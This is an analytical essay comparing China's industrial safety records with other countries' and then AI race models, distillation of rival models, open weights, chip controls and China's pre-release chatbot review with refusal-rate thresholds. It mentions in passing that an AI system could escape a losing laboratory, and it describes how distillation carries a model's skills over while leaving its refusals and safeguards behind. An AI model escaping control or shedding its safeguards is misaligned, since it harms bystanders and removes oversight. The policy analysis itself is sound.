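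Famous accidents are also weak evidence that democracies manage risky technology more safely. An interview published by Schmidt Sciences gives the usual rationale for expecting accidents in China, which is that democratic institutions, a free press and an active civil society keep risky technology safe. Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster seem to support this, but India was a democracy in 1984, a local journalist had warned in print that the Bhopal plant was dangerous, and the plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company. Two of the three best-known nuclear power accidents, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, also happened in democracies.

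Censorship has the opposite effect, because it keeps some Chinese accidents off every list. This matters less for train crashes than for laboratory infections, so the reliability of a record depends on the industry.

### Rockets

The first Long March 3B rocket lifted off from Xichang in south-western China at 3:01 a.m. on 15 February 1996, carrying a communications satellite for Intelsat. Intelsat, an international consortium, had agreed to fly on the untested rocket for a reported $56 million, about half the European price, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Disaster at Xichang*. Two seconds after liftoff the rocket tipped over and began to fly sideways, and after 22 seconds it hit a hillside by the launch centre's main gate. Investigators traced the failure to one bad joint between gold and aluminium in the guidance system, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster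 (part 1)*.

The Chinese government said six people died and 57 were injured. Many Westerners didn't believe these figures. An Israeli television channel showed smuggled footage of flattened houses along the road, and an American engineer saw hundreds of soldiers arrive the next morning. Western media guessed that up to 500 people had died, and a safety presentation by NASA (2005) mentions personal accounts of more than 100 deaths.

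Chen, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, gives good reasons to doubt the highest death tolls. Only one sizeable village, Mayelin, was close enough to lose hundreds of people, and it probably had between 500 and 1,000 residents. If 500 had died there, the village would hardly have grown to 1,600 people by 2010. The launch centre had also been evacuating nearby villages since 1984, and a rocket had killed six people on the ground only a year before the crash. But the evacuation was lax, since at least one of the two engineers who died had stayed in a building he should have left. Chen also cites the lack of evidence of mass deaths on the Chinese internet, which is a weak argument because China censors the internet. A toll in the hundreds seems very unlikely, though 15 or 20 deaths would be hard to rule out.

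The pressure to fix the rocket came largely from abroad. China had lost three commercial satellites in nine launches since 1990, and FlightGlobal reported that insurers would not accept an inconclusive explanation. Before they would cover the next launch, the insurers pushed China to let six American, German and British experts review the investigation. The authorities also moved one village eight kilometres from the pad, and from 1998 they told everyone within 2.5 kilometres to leave before a launch. By May 2024 the Long March 3B had flown 96 times, with 92 complete successes.

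The Cox Report, from an American congressional inquiry, accused China of acquiring sensitive technology through the investigation. The United States tightened its export controls and China left the commercial launch market, so foreign insurers lost most of their influence over Chinese rockets.

People living under the flight paths have gained less than satellite owners. China built its older launch sites far inland for military reasons, so spent rocket stages still fall on land. Officials evacuated more than 180,000 people for one Moon mission in 2013, and debris still damaged two farmhouses, according to ABC News' *China's Space Launches Send People Below Running for Cover* (2013). In 2019 a booster destroyed a building, as MIT Technology Review's *A falling rocket booster just completely flattened a building in China* (2019) reported. In June 2024 another stage, of a type that burns toxic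 propellants, fell over a populated area. China opened a coastal launch site in 2016 but has kept using the inland ones.

In a comparable American accident in January 1997, a Delta II rocket exploded 13 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral and scattered burning debris around the pad. The debris wrecked parked cars but hurt nobody, because the Americans launch from the coast and had kept people out of the danger area.

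China's rockets have also endangered people in other countries. The Long March 5B, which carried the modules of China's space station, puts its main stage of more than 20 tonnes into orbit, and the stage later falls back to Earth uncontrolled. This happened after each of the rocket's four flights between 2020 and 2022, and pieces from the first apparently landed on villages in Ivory Coast. Other space agencies usually steer objects of that size into an empty stretch of ocean, but they are less careful with smaller ones. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022) estimated about a 10 percent chance that falling rocket stages from all countries would kill or injure someone within a decade. The paper also found that the US Air Force had waived its own limit on this risk for 37 of 66 launches.

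Private companies have added a new danger. On 30 June 2024 the start-up Space Pioneer tested the first stage of its Tianlong-3 rocket near the city of Gongyi. The stage was supposed to stay bolted to the stand, but the mounting broke and the stage took off, exploding about 50 seconds later on a hillside 1.5 kilometres away. SpaceNews called the escape apparently unique, although an American Viking rocket had broken loose in a similar way in 1952. The company said nobody was hurt, and China Daily (2024) reported that all the villagers nearby had left before the test. One observer told Supercluster he was shocked at how close the test stand was to people's homes. Space Pioneer had just raised $207 million and was hurrying toward the rocket's first orbital launch. That launch took place in 2026 from Jiuquan, in the Gobi desert, and the rocket failed again, according to China in Space's *Space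 Pioneer's Tianlong-3 Fails During Maiden Flight From Jiuquan [Tianlong-3 Y1]* (2026).

Chinese rockets do seem to pose more danger to people on the ground than American ones. This is the strongest example in the CNAS argument.

### Laboratories and gene editing

In the spring of 2004, less than a year after China had stopped SARS, the virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Staff had taken what they believed was dead virus into an ordinary laboratory, but the treatment meant to kill it had not worked. Two researchers fell ill. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who then infected others. There were nine cases in all. The director of China's disease-control centre lost his job, and in November the State Council issued its first comprehensive rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

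SARS also infected a laboratory worker in Singapore in 2003 and another in Taiwan a few months later, but neither passed it on. All three places made the same basic mistake, but Beijing was slower to notice it. This fits the argument about poor containment better than the argument about carelessness.

The largest known accident of this kind happened in Lanzhou in the summer of 2019. A factory making animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever and joint pain, used expired disinfectant on its waste gas for about four weeks. The wind carried live bacteria over the neighbourhood, and more than 10,000 people were infected. No deaths were reported. Officials revoked the factory's vaccine licences and closed the workshop, but they did not announce until September 2020 that thousands of people had tested positive.

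Britain had a similar failure in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at Pirbright, a site that a government institute shared with a vaccine company. The virus infected cattle on nearby farms, but it very rarely infects people. The organisations on the site had not agreed who should pay to repair the drains. The ministry that licensed the work was also a major customer of the institute, and a later review recommended that a different body take over regulation.

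In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist then at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had deliberately edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but set no penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and since March 2021 China's criminal law has allowed up to seven years for implanting an edited embryo. The United States has no such crime, but since 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to implant edited embryos, through a clause it renews in the budget. An American professor had advised He Jiankui, and several other American scientists had known of his plans and not reported them.

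The later record is hard to judge. A biosecurity law took effect in 2021, and no leak on the scale of Lanzhou has come to light since, but mild infections are easy to miss. American laboratories working with the most dangerous microbes and toxins reported around 200 possible releases a year to the government in the late 2010s. China doesn't seem to publish a comparable figure, so counting published reports would make American laboratories look far worse.

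The origin of COVID-19 also remains unsettled. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said most of the available evidence suggested the virus spread to people from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided the necessary information. If the virus did come from a laboratory in Wuhan, that accident would outweigh everything else in this comparison.

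### High-speed rail

On 23 July 2011, lightning struck signalling equipment near Wenzhou and blew a fuse. Because of a design flaw, the equipment kept showing a section of track as empty while a train was on it. A second train ran into the first, several carriages fell off a viaduct, and forty people died. Within a day, workers buried one of the wrecked carriages at the site, which convinced many people that the railway ministry was destroying evidence. For about a week, Chinese newspapers and social media attacked the ministry with unusual freedom.

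The official inquiry, published that December, was harsher than its critics had expected. It found that the ministry had approved the equipment without proper testing, and it held 54 officials responsible. They included the former minister, Liu Zhijun, who had pushed the network's growth and had already lost his post over corruption. The government slowed trains to 300 kilometres an hour on lines built for 350, and to 200 on lines built for 250. It also temporarily stopped approving new lines. In 2013 it abolished the ministry, which had both run the trains and policed their safety, and divided those jobs between a company and a separate regulator. The fastest trains returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017.

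A passenger-kilometre is one person travelling one kilometre. The distances in the table come from adding up rounded annual figures in China's official statistics.

| Period | Distance travelled (trillion passenger-km) | People on board killed in crashes | Deaths per trillion passenger-km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | 0.17 | 40 | 40 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 235 |
| 2012–2022 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 0.2 |
| Whole period | 5.3 | 41 | 41 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 8 |

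The one death in the second period was a driver, killed in 2022 when his train hit a landslide in Guizhou. The drop from 235 to 0.2 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres exaggerates the improvement, because crashes are rare and a single one can kill many people. When a type of event has not occurred in a given period, a statistical rule of thumb is that its true rate could plausibly be as high as three per period of that length. Three crashes as bad as Wenzhou over the 5.1 trillion passenger-kilometres travelled would mean about 24 deaths per trillion, a tenth of the earlier rate.

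This record would be difficult to fake, because a crash on a line that carries thousands of people a day would have witnesses with phones. Nobody seems to have found a crash that was covered up.

Japan remains the standard, with no passenger killed in a collision or derailment on its bullet trains since they began running in 1964. Spain, a democracy with a free press and Europe's longest high-speed network, has done worse than China since 2011, even though its trains carry a small fraction of China's traffic. In 2013 a train derailed near Santiago de Compostela after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing about 80 people. A collision in Andalusia in January 2026 killed more than 40.

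The record since Wenzhou contradicts Drexel and Kelley's view that the scandal did little for public safety.

### Nuclear power

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami hit the Fukushima plant in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of every reactor running or under construction. China was then building more reactors than any other country. Approvals resumed in October 2012 under stricter standards, and only for sites on the coast. The government has still not allowed any commercial plant inland, where an accident could contaminate a river that millions of people drink from.

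China now has about 60 reactors, and its government says none has had an event rated 2 or higher on the international scale, which runs from 1 to 7. This is a good record, but it is too short to show that China's reactors are less likely to melt down than others. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, and China had accumulated only about 600 reactor-years by the end of 2024.

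| If Chinese reactors were... | Meltdowns expected in 600 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| as safe as the world average | 0.15 | 86% |
| five times as dangerous | 0.75 | 47% |

So even if China's reactors were five times as dangerous as the average, it would have had nearly a 50% chance of a clean record. How it handles small problems is better evidence. In 2021 a few fuel rods cracked in a reactor at Taishan, near Hong Kong, which a Chinese company runs with the French utility EDF as a minority partner. The public learned of it because EDF's reactor-building subsidiary had asked the American government for permission to help, and someone told CNN. EDF said that in France it would have shut the reactor down. The Chinese operator announced a shutdown about eight days later. The radiation stayed within the legal limits, and the dispute was about how cautious to be. But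 without a foreign partner, outsiders would have known much less about the problem.

China's nuclear industry has had foreign involvement from the start. French companies supplied its first large commercial plant, at Daya Bay, after more than a million people in neighbouring Hong Kong had signed a petition against it. One agency, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, licenses each reactor before construction and again before operation, and it has invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to review its work.

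### Driving software

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was driving itself at 116 kilometres an hour on a motorway in Anhui, with a student at the wheel, when it reached roadworks. The software warned her about the obstacle and began to slow the car. She took over, but within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour and caught fire, and all three young women inside died.

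Xiaomi, like its competitors, had marketed the system as "smart driving", although the driver was supposed to watch the road at all times. In April the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using such terms in advertisements and testing unfinished software on customers. It also required them to get approval before sending out updates that change how a car drives. In September Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 cars to fix the software, and the ministry published a draft of the first compulsory safety standard for driver assistance, due to apply from 2027. The draft came six months after the crash, which is fast for a product that carmakers treat as central to their sales.

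Robotaxis, which have no driver to take over, have also had failures. In August 2025 a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger drove into a deep construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger climbed out unhurt. That December a robotaxi in Zhuzhou, Hunan, hit two pedestrians.

The American comparison is Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise tried to play down the accident, much as a Chinese company might have, and did not at first make the dragging clear to regulators. A state regulator with the power to withdraw Cruise's permits suspended them three weeks after the accident, and the company eventually admitted to filing a false report.

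Nobody can yet say which country's driving software is safer. Since 2021, American companies have had to report serious crashes to the federal government, which publishes the reports. The government has linked misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also publishes its crashes per mile. Chinese companies release much less data. But China's government must approve each car model before sale, while carmakers in the United States certify their own compliance with federal standards.

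### A dam in Ecuador

The CNAS argument also rests on Chinese construction abroad, where the best-known case is the Coca Codo Sinclair dam in Ecuador. The state-owned company Sinohydro built it near an active volcano, mostly with a Chinese loan. An accident in a shaft killed 13 workers in 2014, two years before the dam opened, and inspectors later found thousands of cracks in the steel that feeds water to the turbines. But Ecuador's government chose the site and wanted the dam quickly, and Ecuadorian prosecutors have accused senior politicians of taking bribes from Sinohydro. Colombian and Brazilian companies were building the Hidroituango dam in neighbouring Colombia when a blocked tunnel forced about 25,000 people from their homes in 2018.

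In 2021 AidData, a research group at an American university, reported that 35 percent of Belt and Road infrastructure projects had run into major problems. That figure includes corruption, labour disputes and protests as well as bad construction, so it is not an accident rate.

### What separates the good records from the bad

Five conditions seem relevant: a licence required before operation, a single regulator responsible for safety, failures that can be counted, foreign partners or standards, and exports that a disaster would harm. The entries below are judgements, and several are disputable.

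| Industry in China | Licence first | One regulator | Failures easy to count | Foreign partners or standards | Exports at stake | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail since 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Very good |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Small ones only | Yes | Yes | Good so far |
| Driving software | Since 2025 | No | Partly | Some | Yes | Too early to say |
| Rockets | Yes | No | Yes | Few since the 1990s | Few | Good for satellites, poor for people below |
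| Laboratories | Yes | No | No | Some | Few | Poor, perhaps improving |

With five industries and five conditions, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. Changes within one industry are more informative. Before the Wenzhou crash, the railway already needed approval for its equipment, could not hide a serious accident, and hoped to sell trains abroad, yet the crash still killed 40 people. Afterwards, the government changed the speed of the trains, the pace of construction and who regulated the operator. This fits Jia and Nie's finding that coal mines became deadlier when the provinces both managed them and supervised their safety. A separate regulator therefore probably matters more than the other conditions, though engineers would also have learned from the crash under the old ministry.

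The rocket record suggests that safety also depends on who gets hurt, which the table does not show. Insurers made the Long March 3B reliable because they had to pay for lost satellites. They had no such reason to care about farmhouses in Hunan, and rocket stages kept falling on them. A rail passenger can choose to fly instead, and a driver can buy another brand of car. The villagers were not customers, so the market did not protect them and they depended on the state.

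AI appears to do poorly on this test, because most of the people harmed by an engineered pathogen or a runaway program would not be the developer's customers. China's AI companies certainly care about their reputation in export markets, but that could make their models more accurate and reliable without making them harder to misuse. A criminal choosing among downloadable models would prefer the one with the weakest safeguards.

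AI only partly meets the other conditions. China reviews public AI services before release, but how closely this resembles reactor licensing depends on what the reviewers test for. Once people have copied a published model, no regulator can stop its use by withdrawing a licence. Ordinary chatbot failures are easy to count, but the risk of an AI catastrophe would be even harder to estimate than the risk of a meltdown, because there is no worldwide rate to start from. AI also has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, and no foreign partner works inside a Chinese laboratory as EDF does at Taishan.

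Most of these gaps also exist in the United States, which does not license frontier models before release and has no single agency responsible for their safety. American developers have more to fear from courts and reporters, however, as Cruise's experience shows. The evidence from these industries therefore supports the claim that China protects bystanders badly where nobody powerful speaks for them, and much better where the central government has decided that an accident would be intolerable. This claim is narrower than the one CNAS makes.

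Fukushima is the only one of these cases where Beijing slowed a favoured industry because of an accident abroad, before anyone in China had been hurt. A foreign AI accident could have the same effect if it were as public and frightening, and if Chinese officials believed their own systems could fail the same way.

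## Whether being behind leads a country to take more risk

*Catalyzing Crisis*, by Drexel and Withers, claims that, historically, countries that believe they are slightly behind in a technology race take the greatest risks to catch up. Beijing's sense of being behind could therefore make an AI catastrophe more likely, even though the American lead benefits the United States. This argument does not depend on censorship or frightened officials, so if it is correct, the United States would also take more risk if China pulled ahead.

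Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races, and the models disagree about whether the follower is the problem.

### A race in which the winner can ruin everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

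A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

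The formula comes from the follower's incentive to undercut the leader on safety. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the follower does better by cutting its precautions and overtaking.

Here are two teams with an enmity of 0.8. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the columns matters.

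| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage in capability | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Safety level the follower must go below to win | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Follower's payoff from winning that way | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Follower's payoff from letting the leader win | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 25% |

If the leader in the close race tried to be more careful and chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth much more to the follower than the 0.1 it would get from losing. The leader would then have to cut its own precautions, and both would keep lowering their safety until the follower had nothing left to gain.

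In this model, the danger comes from how close the race is. The follower would take more risk than the leader, but that never causes a catastrophe because the leader always wins. If the United States is the leader, every catastrophe in this version of the model starts there, and China contributes by being close behind.

Drexel and Withers's argument is better supported if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.5, and a team half as capable chooses 0.25. But a weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker, so even in this case the team that is behind never causes the disaster.

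Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before any team's capability is known. In the formulas below, *x* is a team's own capability, and safety never exceeds 1.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 0.8, *μ* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*; otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] | 33% |
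| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*; otherwise (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + 1 | 38% |

Ignorance is safest, which surprised the researchers. More enmity always makes things worse or leaves them unchanged. Extra teams usually make things worse too.

### Luck and secrecy

In real research a weaker group sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add luck to the model. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety, the chance that country *i* beats country *j* is

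exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)].

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead results in a win. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each skipped precaution raises the chance of winning by more.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals who can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and cut corners. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

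So far, AI looks like a race in which a lead is not very decisive. Leads have lasted months before rivals caught up, and anyone can test a released model. In this model of the race, that is fairly good news. It would be worse news if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead grew by itself.

Two extensions of the model are less comforting. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both countries spend less on safety, since each gets less benefit from its own precautions. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, because a system can escape from a laboratory that loses the race. And if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy racing against one will cut its own precautions in response. But Emery-Xu and colleagues assume this difference between regimes, by analogy with the greater care democracies take to limit casualties in war, so the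 model is not evidence that China minds disasters less.

### When the follower is the dangerous one

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), comes closest to providing theoretical support for Drexel and Withers. It models two countries that learn more about a technology over time. At each step, a country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

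The world can become safer when a follower catches up. A follower that wants to compete immediately has to use its newest and least understood version, but once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it has had time to make safer. In one of the draft's examples, the newest version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster each time a country deploys it, compared with 1 percent for the better-understood version.

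Being behind leads a country to take more risk only if it would hate to lose and its inferior version of the technology still has a decent chance of winning. Otherwise the follower waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous, as in the simpler model. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to a footrace in which runners far behind give up, while those a little way behind can win only by cutting the corner. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

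The models differ mainly in whether a follower ever gets to act. For AI, the draft seems more realistic on this point, since DeepSeek can release a model regardless of what OpenAI is doing. It is less realistic in assuming a prize that ends the competition, because nobody knows whether AI has one.

### What happened in earlier races

The most relevant historical cases are military. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Drexel and Withers are right that feeling behind matters, but here the country that felt behind was the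 United States, which was actually ahead. The case also involves building too many weapons, which is different from skipping safety checks.

The early nuclear industry offers better evidence that countries take more risk when they are behind. The Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb four years after the United States, built its Mayak plutonium plant hurriedly. The plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river from 1949, and a waste tank there exploded in 1957. Being behind seems to have made Britain careless too, even though it was a democracy. Britain trailed both superpowers and wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it, so its engineers altered the fuel in a reactor at Windscale in ways that reduced the safety margin. The reactor caught fire less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion.

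Countries in the lead took large risks as well. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed this was very unlikely, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany had surrendered two months earlier. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Followers have less excuse for such accidents because leaders run into new hazards first.

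In the Moon race, both sides cut corners at once. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts, and in April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a Soyuz capsule that engineers knew had faults. In 1968 NASA, by then ahead, sent a crew around the Moon on its new rocket's first crewed flight, partly because it feared the Soviets would get there first. That is how Armstrong and colleagues would expect a leader with a close rival to behave.

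Many countries that were behind have declined to race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't. South Africa secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues count South Africa as a case where the gap with the leader was small, which is odd because the superpowers had thousands of bombs.

China's nuclear record is mixed evidence on whether being behind leads a country to take more risk. In 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, a frightening kind of test that the Soviet Union had carried out ten years earlier. But for the next half century China kept a small arsenal and made little effort to match those of the superpowers.

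There are examples on both sides. They show that countries that are behind sometimes take large risks, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to establish that these countries take more risk than leaders do.

### How far behind China is

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has reportedly estimated that China has about 5 percent of America's computing power and trails by about two years. That implies a twentyfold gap in computing power, compared with more than tenfold in the estimate Remler cites. Liang is well placed to know, but he needs more chips and so has some reason to stress the shortage.

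The difference in spending is also large. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The same month, Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion that year. Neither figure is purely for AI, and both companies have since raised their plans. State money doesn't close the gap, since the entire national AI fund would have covered about a month of Amazon's spending.

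Benchmarks suggest a shorter lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap looks smaller partly because repeating a result takes less computing power than reaching it first, since the follower already knows that it is possible and often roughly how to do it. Developers can also train their models to do well on familiar tests. Benchmarks compare only released models, so they miss anything American laboratories have not released.

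The length of the lag affects which model applies. A developer two years behind may have no realistic chance of winning, so it loses little by waiting. A developer seven months behind is closer to the frustrated but capable follower in the draft by Stafford and colleagues. Even then, it would gamble only if the prize were worth the risk, and AI Plus suggests that Beijing cares at least as much about putting AI to use as about reaching a decisive breakthrough first.

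Companies also make most of the safety decisions, and their closest rivals are usually in the same country. DeepSeek competes with Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, while OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google. If a close race leads developers to cut corners on safety, the leading American companies have at least as much reason to do so as Chinese ones.

### Copying answers and giving models away

Developers with few processors try to avoid repeating work that takes a lot of computing power. One way is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A weaker model can then learn methods from a strong model's worked solutions instead of finding them through compute-intensive trial and error. In 2025, DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. One of them outperformed a similar small model that had learned by trial and error.

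The same method works on a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation.

Distillation tends to transfer a model's skills better than its refusals. A developer that trains a model on another model's answers to mathematics and programming problems gets a model that can solve them, but those answers contain little about what the original model would refuse to do. The new model also lacks the original developer's testing and monitoring. Distillation therefore shortens the time before a dangerous skill appears in a model with weaker safeguards.

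A developer that copies a rival's model could collect its refusals as cheaply as its other answers, and teaching a model to refuse takes very little computing power compared with training it. A shortage of chips helps explain why a company copies its rivals, but does little to justify weak safeguards.

The chip shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights. A company with few processors can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but customers who download the model can run it on their own hardware. Some foreign companies that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese server will use a Chinese model this way. Free models also attract programmers and take business from American companies that charge for access, which helps the Chinese government if it wants other countries to build on Chinese technology.

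A developer can't recall a published model, but publishing the weights benefits safety because outside researchers can examine them for flaws the developer missed. They can't do this with Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship models.

Being behind seems to explain the choice to publish model weights better than being Chinese does. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, when it was trailing OpenAI. Alibaba has not published the weights of some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max. This may be the best version of Drexel and Withers's argument, since a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to take the risk of publishing.

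### What a follower can learn

A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes. Britain's Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and two Comets broke up in mid-air in 1954. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and American manufacturers used the findings in designing their own jets. Boeing's 707 entered service in 1958 and soon dominated the market.

Chinese AI developers have a similar opportunity. American companies have published much of what they know about training models to refuse dangerous requests and testing them for dangerous abilities. But they keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them, and nobody can learn from an accident that a company hides. Chinese developers may also have less time to learn than Boeing, which had four years. A developer seven months behind might release its own version before investigators had worked out what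 went wrong with the original.

A small improvement in safety methods can increase the overall danger by leading the follower to deploy technology it would otherwise hold back. In one example from the draft by Stafford and colleagues, the follower holds back its newest technology when the risk of disaster is 18 percent but deploys it when the risk is 16 percent. A large enough improvement still reduces the danger.

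Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Both sides would keep to it out of self-interest, but when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

### Whether chip controls reduce the risk

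The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Drexel supports the restrictions, but if being slightly behind makes a country reckless, a policy that keeps China slightly behind could make it more reckless.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, so controls help only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 67 percent. The draft by Stafford and colleagues implies that controls reduce the risk if they leave China too far behind to compete, but may increase it if they turn China from an equal into a frustrated follower.

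Delay itself reduces risk, and that benefit can be weighed against the extra recklessness. If the yearly risk is small, delaying a capability by one year removes about a fifth of the risk over five years. That gain disappears if the controls make each of the remaining four years 25 percent more dangerous. With a two-year delay, the remaining three years would have to become about 67 percent more dangerous to cancel the gain. A long delay is therefore probably worth some extra hostility, but a delay of a few months could easily do more harm than good, especially if Chinese developers respond by copying and publishing more.

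Export controls are also supposed to give American developers time to be careful, but a longer lead over DeepSeek gives OpenAI little extra time if Anthropic is only weeks behind.

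## How Chinese regulators handle severe AI risks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Drexel and Kelley argued that this mostly keeps companies obedient to the party. The reviews may instead make a catastrophe less likely, depending on what the reviewers check for.

### From registration to release

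A Chinese company can experiment with a new model internally without asking permission, because the main regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI of July 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that some duties still apply to training. When the company does offer a service, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can inspect its training data, how workers annotated it, and the algorithms.

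To launch a chatbot, a company files an application with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and that office forwards it to Beijing. The company also enters its algorithm in a national registry that the CAC first built for recommendation algorithms. The application includes a security assessment, which the company can carry out itself. CAC teams also run their own checks, which Singer and Sheehan report focus on how models answer politically sensitive questions. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

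The assessment follows a standard written by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The standard is formally advisory, but regulators judge applications by it. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of those it is asked. A further 500 questions, many of them about Chinese politics and history, are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss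 China altogether.

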